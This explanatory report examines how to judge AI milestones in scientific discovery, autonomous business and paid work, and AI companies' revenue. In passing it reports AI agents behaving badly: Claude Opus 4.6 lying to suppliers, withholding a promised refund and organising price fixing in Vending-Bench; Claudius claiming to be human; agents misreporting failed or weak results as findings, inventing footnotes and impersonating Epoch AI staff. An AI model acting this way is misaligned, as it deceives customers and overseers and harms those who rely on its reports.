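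Claude also made the checking faster. With its help, the researchers cut the time needed to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes. It produced a first complete model of one particle from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But it also made mistakes. Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that Claude recommended an additive that kept DNA from entering the cells, which delayed the team by two weeks. Claude also skipped a standard step in the image processing, and the resulting map was mixed up with its own mirror image.

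The experiment confirmed that these proteins can form vaults in *E. coli*, but it didn't show whether they do so in their natural hosts or what vaults are for. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, found the database search unsurprising because earlier work had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria. He thought the laboratory confirmation was the real advance. Leonard Rome, who co-discovered vaults and now advises the project, told *Science* that it was hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's enormous resources.

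### The dispute over a new enzyme system

Anthropic had already made a stronger claim for Claude's independence. On 23 September, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA, that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

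Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a long run of repeated DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene and a gene for an unknown protein. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues name the system ART and report that each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long and that infected cells make separate pieces of RNA from the repeats.

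A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described parts of ART, namely a reverse transcriptase of this kind and the region next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the two genes. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it could edit genes.

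Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found them in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. He says the group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic credits its AI with finding. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

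Mestre told CNN that his material might have reached the model through training, though he doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately. He thinks it more likely that people contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. After the vault announcement, Mestre raised a similar concern about software he had developed with Claude to model bacterial and viral vaults. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses.

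Even if Mestre's group found ART first, Claude may have found it independently. Yoon and colleagues say records of the agents' work show Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing the repeats. This is evidence of independent discovery, but it comes from the company making the claim, and it can't rule out that something in Claude's training made it more likely to notice the repeats. Mestre's preferred explanation also has some support. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and thinks AI is better at finding rare things in large amounts of data than at making imaginative breakthroughs.

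ART would not meet a pass condition based on open problems, even if Claude worked entirely alone, because it does not answer a question that specialists had already posed. It is a promising observation that raises a new question.

### Research that needs no laboratory

If slow laboratory work were the only obstacle, AI should do well in sciences whose experiments run on a computer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research on AI itself. The study gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of credit for the model, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's results as if they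 were conference submissions.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, but then rejected these hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

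In dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers and raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In mathematics, an agent that settled for a weak result would have no proof for Lean to accept, but here it could write up an inadequate study and stop.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are a very small sample, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed much the same faults in an attempt at one of the questions. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result may be out of date. But the agents failed mainly at judging what to test and when a question had been answered, and faster laboratory robots would not fix those failures.

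Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable, and because developers can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A test that required "a paper accepted at a conference" would therefore be easy to pass by luck.

### Rediscovering old breakthroughs

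Researchers have proposed testing AI on discoveries that people have already made, so that experts know the answer in advance. Yin suggests seven tests. In one, an AI receives the positions of objects in the night sky and must infer Kepler's laws and conclude that the planets orbit the sun. In another, it watches simulated strings vibrate and must find the equation

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the string's displacement at position x and time t, and c is a constant. It would have to invent the necessary calculus itself. Other tests include rediscovering Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and an efficient way to sort a list.

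Yin forbids training on human knowledge, since almost any large collection of text would reveal the answers. This rules out today's language models. He also leaves out chemistry, biology and geology because they require physical experiments or have too few observations. The tests therefore avoid physical experiments, which make experimental science hard to automate. An AI that passed most of them would have shown great scientific ability, but not that it could handle contaminated samples or a two-week delay.

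The Einstein test, which the computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues proposed in 2026, comes closer to real research. A committee chooses a past breakthrough and gives the AI only the knowledge that existed beforehand, such as physics before Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. The AI can ask for experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results if scientists of the time could have obtained them. The AI passes if its answer is equivalent to or better than the historical discovery.

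Removing every later clue from the training data would be very difficult, and clues can be subtle. An instruction to think about light and moving clocks, for example, would show the AI where to look. Choosing a known breakthrough also spares the AI part of the work, because the committee already knows that the question is important and has an answer, whereas Einstein had no assurance of either.

In 2025, Co-Scientist went through something similar to a rediscovery test when it proposed an explanation of how certain genes spread between bacteria, and the explanation matched researchers' unpublished laboratory findings. Testing a model on unpublished results is a practical way to hide the answer from it, but Mestre's complaint shows why researchers must also keep those results out of any AI system whose developer might train on them.

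### What would count as a discovery

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that experts would not agree on when AI had made a new discovery. It argues that a correct finding is fairly easy to produce, for example by combining a few known facts, but an interesting and important one is hard. Scientists judge importance partly by taste and fashion. When researchers develop ideas in conversation with a model, it is also hard to tell afterwards how much credit the model deserves. AlphaFold doesn't settle the question, because some people see it as a very powerful calculation rather than a new idea that others can understand and build on.

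RAND expected mathematics to be easier because a computer can verify a proof. It was right about mathematics, and the arguments over ART and vaults fit its prediction for science. Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by listing questions in advance, as Epoch AI did with its set of Erdős problems. "What do vaults do?" would be a good candidate because biologists agreed that it mattered long before Anthropic took it up, though biologists would still have to agree that an experiment had answered it.

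A vaguer pass condition is easier to dispute. In *AI #191*, thezvi reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and considers that share far too low. But the Nobel committees often take decades to recognize a discovery, and even AlphaFold's creators waited four years. Anyone who wants an answer by 2027 will have to rely on someone other than the committees to judge what deserves the prize.

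### Between mathematics and business

AI should generally take longer to solve famous problems in experimental science than in mathematics, because each attempt costs more and its result is less certain. If an experiment takes three weeks and each round depends on the last, a laboratory can complete about 17 rounds in a year. It can test many hypotheses in each round, within the limits of its money and staff.

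There are still good reasons to expect an AI to answer a well-known scientific question before one can reliably run a business without help. A researcher can start again with a fresh dish of cells, and one success can make up for many failures, as it did with the Covid proteins. If the pass condition lets people carry out the experiments, an AI could also pass without better robots.

That order could reverse for problems whose answers take years to confirm. An AI might design a cure for a cancer in 2027, but if the trials last until 2033, an AI that learned to run a shop in 2030 would reach its milestone first.

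## Running a business and doing paid work without a human

Running a business takes longer than answering a question and involves many jobs, any of which can go wrong. Nobody appears to have documented an AI passing Suleyman's business test. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that have run real and simulated small shops and attempted work people are normally paid to do.

### What Suleyman asked for

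Suleyman set out the test in a 2023 column for MIT Technology Review. As quoted by Analytics India Magazine, the instruction to the AI begins "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", and the AI has $100,000 to invest. Suleyman expected the AI to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

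According to Information Age, he wanted to know whether a machine could have a meaningful effect in the world. He was not trying to measure intelligence. Fortune reports that he also complained that Turing's original test doesn't show whether a system can plan.

In 2023 he thought AI would be creating and selling products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. In December 2025 he again expected agents to pass his test within two years, according to notes on the podcast *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). In the same interview he said science would be harder for AI than economic autonomy because it requires new knowledge. Barnett had expected AI to master proofs before most paid work, but his forecast covered only the part of science that a computer can check.

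Suleyman restated the test in January 2026 to include legality, asking whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million" (quoted in Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). The test would show whether AI can plan and make decisions within real-world rules, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman*.

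Metatrends' newsletter article *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* claims that the test "is already being passed". Nobody seems to have published the accounts needed to make that claim convincing, which would show the starting money, the costs, the final balance and what work people did. More recently, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. That model is too new for anyone to have followed such a business for the few months that Suleyman allows.

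### What a pass would show

It is unclear whether the $1 million in the pass condition means sales, profit or a final balance. "Make $1 million on a retail web platform" could mean sales, which a shop could reach with no profit by buying $100,000 of stock and selling it at cost, ten times over. The Decoder describes the target as a $1 million profit, which would leave the AI with $1.1 million. The January wording most naturally means a final balance of $1 million.

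On that reading, the target is extremely high, because a business has to grow by about 47% every month to multiply its money by ten in six months. A well-run shop that earned 20% on its capital in that time would please most owners but still fail the test. Hackaday objects that most people would fail it too. This isn't a serious problem for a test of capability, since most people would also fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But with a target this high, an AI could run a shop competently for years before it passes.

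An AI could also pass by luck. A gambler making fair bets could turn $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten, and no set of fair bets gives a better chance unless the gambler can end up in debt. Fair bets keep the average final balance at $100,000, and a 10% chance of ending with $1 million already accounts for that whole average.

If 22 gamblers bet independently and each has that 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

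1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

Choosing which product to sell online is partly a bet of this kind, even when nobody involved thinks of it as gambling.

Borrowing makes luck more powerful. If the AI can lose its $100,000 and a further L thousand dollars of someone else's money, the limit on p becomes

(100 + L)/(1,000 + L)

With $400,000 of credit, this is 500/1,400, or about 36%.

Repeated attempts are much better evidence. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, five or more successes in ten independent attempts would happen only about 0.16% of the time. Even four or more would be fairly convincing, at about 1.3%. But ten attempts would need $1 million of capital and might still fail to identify a very capable AI. An AI that succeeded 30% of the time would turn each $100,000 into at least $300,000 on average, yet it would reach four or more successes in ten attempts only about 35% of the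 time.

A sound version of the test would therefore need rules such as these:

- the organisers fix the number of attempts in advance and publish every result;
- the AI may not gamble, borrow or trade financial assets;
- the final balance counts only after refunds, taxes, unpaid bills and the cost of running the AI;
- a log records everything that people did, including each decision they approved or refused;
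- customers don't know that an AI runs the shop, so that it can't live off its own novelty;
- human shopkeepers receive the same money and the same time.

Lowering the target would also help. Earning a modest profit in eight shops out of ten is closer to what most people mean by running a business, and an AI is less likely to do that by luck if the shops face ordinary competition.

### Simulated shops

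The simulation closest to Suleyman's test is Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to keep. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens.

In the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the simulation. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because it acted as if goods had arrived before they had. In one such run, Claude decided to close the business, then tried to report the $2 fee still leaving its account to the FBI as a cybercrime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these collapses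 and when a model ran out of room for its earlier text, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

Andon Labs followed this in November 2025 with Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, sixteen times its starting money.

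Models have already managed a tenfold return in a simulation. That is much less impressive than doing it with $100,000, because a vending machine needs little capital, and investing 200 times as much in it would not sell 200 times as many snacks. The models also had plenty of room to improve, as Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

How Opus 4.6 made its money also matters under Suleyman's January wording. It promised a customer a refund and decided not to send it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it organised price fixing with the other agents. A real business that did this could break the law. The model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, but its profit from a simulated shop is still weak evidence that it could run a real one profitably and legally.

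### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop in this experiment, called Project Vend, was a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through Anthropic's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

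Claudius could find suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Staff also persuaded it to give out discount codes. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed that a staff discount made little sense and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

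The shop did better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer Claude models ran it with better search tools and a system for tracking customers and costs, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic had also appointed a second AI as chief executive, but it helped less than simple procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The chief executive approved most requests for lenient treatment, perhaps because it was much the same model as Claudius and had similar habits.

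Claudius remained too easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until somebody mentioned that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar machine in their newsroom, they convinced it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Many of these customers were trying to trick the shop, which ordinary office workers would have been less likely to do. But an online shop with $100,000 in the bank would attract people who try just as hard to trick it for money. An agent trained to be helpful is at a disadvantage against them, because training on human feedback rewards it for giving people what they ask for.

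Both phases used models that are now old. Newer models are clearly more capable, but it is less clear that they can manage money without supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents from October 2026 in which AI agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

### Freelance projects

A business also has to produce work that customers will pay for. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and had earned $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The agent succeeds if a client would accept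 its work as at least as good.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete.

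Some of the sixfold increase comes from the test's set-up rather than from progress in the models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the index with the company Scale Labs, gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, which they could operate by clicking and typing. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. This is a fair way to find out what current AI can do.

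The failures look better at a glance than on inspection. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a far better model than earlier AIs had, but the prongs were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work, and an AI judge might have accepted it too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until the overall success rate it gave older models matched the rate from human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the true rate, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the true rate. To judge the work properly, the AI would have to open the files in the right programs and use those programs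 competently, which the agents doing the work find hard.

A 15.8% success rate makes it difficult to build a business. The average project had paid $600, so if Fable 5 took on such projects at random and clients paid only for acceptable work, it would earn about $95 per attempt. The test allowed it to spend up to $150 on each project. A seller who spent that much would lose about $55 per attempt, before counting angry clients and the cost of finding new ones. To break even, the seller would need a 25% success rate, although one who knew in advance which projects the AI could do would need a much lower rate.

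### Partial credit and finished work

Scores for professional work can differ a lot depending on whether partly finished tasks earn credit. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks with ten requirements each and meets ten, eight and six of them. It has met 80% of the requirements but completed only one of the three tasks.

This difference probably explains most of a puzzling jump in scores on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 1,490 professional tasks that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built with help from more than 250 industry experts. At its release in June, the best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2% overall, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. On the hardest tasks, the average over all the agents was 2.6%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores on the same benchmark of 59.3% for the company's new model, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5,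 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Fable 5.

OpenAI didn't state in September which measure it had used. When it compared models on the benchmark again in November, it used partial credit, and the score for its newest model covered 122 tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The September figures very likely use partial credit too, since the November comparison puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above its predecessor. If so, the 26.2% and the 59.3% measure different things and don't show that performance doubled in three months.

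Other results also suggest that these models do not finish half of such tasks. A June test of office work by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave models thousands of disorganised files and conflicting requests from colleagues. Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

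### Whether AI can do Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, where the people who set the tasks know exactly what they would accept. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 with three tasks, and the models failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch, even after making about forty comments on it. ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser agent, copied an article's text into a publishing site but invented the footnotes.

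Ho gave AI a 10% chance of building the website by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. He gave it a 50% chance of doing the publishing task by mid-2028 and of writing the article by about the end of 2028. He expected this order even though publishing is tedious work that takes him about two hours and he found writing the article easier than building the website.

The larger test in October used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

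Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job.

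The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse where the standard was hard to put into words, as with much of the knowledge that businesses never record. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

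Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general AI capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. The report was published on 17 November, three days before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes progress on the test look slower than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing such tasks, the remaining ones will always look hard. The eleven tasks are more realistic than most benchmarks, but they come from one research institute and can't represent office work in general.

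The table sets the results for paid and office work beside the measure that each test used.

| Test | What the figure counts | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | Tasks with every requirement met | Fable 5 | 3% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Projects a client would accept | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, June 2026 | Tasks passed | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 26.2% |
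| Agents' Last Exam, September 2026 | Probably partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Share of requirements met | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% |

Partly finished work can save a person time, so it can bring AI companies revenue. It is much less useful to an AI that works alone, because nobody is there to finish it. Even a high completion rate on economic benchmarks would not be enough, because their tasks are already clearly defined. In a whole job, somebody also has to notice that a task needs doing, find out what the client wants and decide what to do next. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

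### Errors over many steps

Long jobs are hard partly because small error rates add up. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step job without a mistake. With 1,000 steps, that chance falls to about 0.004%. To get back to 37%, the agent would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time. A job that is ten times as long therefore requires about a tenth of the error rate per step for the same chance of success.

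People make plenty of mistakes in long jobs too, but they usually notice and fix them. If an agent makes an error at a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The table shows the effect when e is 1%.

| Errors repaired in time | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
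| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of errors helps as much as making a tenth as many. An agent using Lean can do this with almost no extra effort because Lean flags errors in a proof, but in a shop, the only sign of a bad price may be a month of low sales. GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment, which shows that an agent can examine the evidence of a mistake and still not recognise the mistake.

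A second agent can catch some errors. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a critic improved the freelance work, which the agents doing it tended to overrate. But a critic built from the same model may miss the same errors, as Project Vend's AI chief executive apparently did. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, when one false belief can cause dozens.

The evidence on how much task length matters is mixed. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeed no less often on projects that took a professional longer, which agrees with what Mertens and colleagues found for ordinary office tasks. Hours of human work are a poor measure of the number of steps at which an agent can go wrong, so this result is consistent with the arithmetic. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing a short piece of music. Ho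 cites an estimate that the tasks AI can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter when it has to operate a computer by sight than in the headline measurements, which come mostly from software.

Models can also make a long series of good decisions when the rules are clear. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which one bad choice can weaken a player for the rest of a run. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models know a lot about the game, which came out years ago, but they also did reasonably well at its 2026 sequel.

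A shop differs from both the game and the 100-step job because most of its errors are cheap and a few are ruinous. An AI shopkeeper that makes 100 decisions a week and gets 1% of them wrong will make about 26 mistakes in six months. If a typical mistake costs $20, the total is about $520, which a shop with $100,000 can afford. But if one mistake in a hundred is a disaster, such as paying a fraudulent supplier or signing an illegal contract, the shop has about a 23% chance of at least one disaster in that time, and an ability to recover from errors won't help once the money is gone. Ho came close to a mistake that couldn't be undone when the browser agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent his article, with its invented footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers.

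Suleyman's rules let a person approve decisions at various points, which could prevent most disasters. If the person stopped nine out of ten disasters, the risk of one occurring over six months would fall from 23% to under 3%. This might take only a few minutes a week if the person knew which decisions to check. An AI could therefore pass Suleyman's version of the test well before it could safely run a shop alone.

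## Large economic returns from AI products

A company that sells AI doesn't need its models to work alone, because the customer usually has someone who can check the output and finish the job. AI products can therefore bring in very large sums while agents still fail to complete most freelance projects on their own.

Suppose a consultant earns $60 an hour and takes ten hours to write a report. If an AI tool does a fraction f of the work, and checking and correcting its output takes a fraction c of the original ten hours, the tool saves

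$600 × (f − c)

With f = 40% and c = 10%, a tool that never finishes a report still saves $180 on each one. The consultant's employer could sensibly pay up to that amount per report to use it.

By the same formula, such a tool stops selling when checking its output takes as long as doing the work, because f and c are then equal and the tool saves nothing. Finding one number in a long PDF is an example.

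Developers also earn money from output that nobody uses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. An agent that succeeds on its third attempt can therefore bring in about three times as much as one that succeeds on its first.

### Four measures of economic returns

"Economic returns from AI" may mean a developer's revenue, its profit, its customers' gains, or national output. These can differ widely even for a single sale.

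Suppose a design studio pays $1,000 a month for an AI tool that saves its designers $3,000 worth of time, and the developer spends $1,200 a month providing the tool. The developer has $1,000 in revenue but loses $200, while the studio gains $2,000. If the designers use the saved time to produce other things that people want, the country gains about $1,800, which is the value of the time saved minus the cost of providing the tool. If the designers work less instead, national output may not rise.

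Adding the developer's revenue to the studio's savings would count the $1,000 twice, since the studio pays it out of those savings. A developer can also increase its revenue by selling below cost, in which case its investors pay for part of the customers' gains.

### The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company published them itself. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and in November it added third-quarter results. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was $33.24 billion, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

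Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, though it is still very fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144% the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

OpenAI is still a private company, so most of its figures come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. One such person put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

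Reports about OpenAI more often give its annualised revenue, an estimate of what it would earn in a year at its current pace. OpenAI calculates this figure by adding its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

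A growing company's annualised revenue can be far higher than its revenue over the past year. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, but its revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion. A forecaster who wrote "$50 billion a year" as a pass condition without specifying which measure to use could argue that it had been met or that it hadn't.

A forecast can also be mistaken for a current figure. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Ten days later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, described two newer reports, one that the figure was nearly $50 billion in September and one that OpenAI expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The $70 billion in the earlier report was probably this year-end forecast.

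Even the forecast now looks too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, people familiar with its finances told the Journal. They largely blamed the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

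The table compares the two companies and shows where each figure comes from.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion (company) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | About $68 billion (four times the quarter's revenue) | Close to $50 billion (company) |
| Annualised revenue, end of November | Not published | $50 billion (unnamed sources) |
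| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% (company) | −109% (unnamed sources) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion (company) | About $750 billion (Wall Street Journal) |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable because the companies have calculated revenue differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, for example, a seller might report either $100 or $80, depending on its contract and accounting method.

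### Profit and spending

Whether Anthropic makes money depends on the measure. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, but generated $3.9 billion in cash from operations.

Anthropic's net loss came mostly from convertible notes, a form of debt that lenders can exchange for shares, and had little to do with selling AI. When investors decided the company was worth more, those shares became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss of $72.4 billion, although it paid out no cash.

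The operating result is a better guide because it subtracts the costs of running the business from revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than it does under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and would have made a profit without them.

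Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's positive cash flow shows it is profitable, but he wrote before the company published its third-quarter operating loss. Over the second and third quarters together, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $400 million on revenue of $28.5 billion, so it is safer to say the company roughly broke even.

OpenAI is much further from profit. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. But it lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. Unnamed sources expect it to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The same report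 says OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion for 2026.

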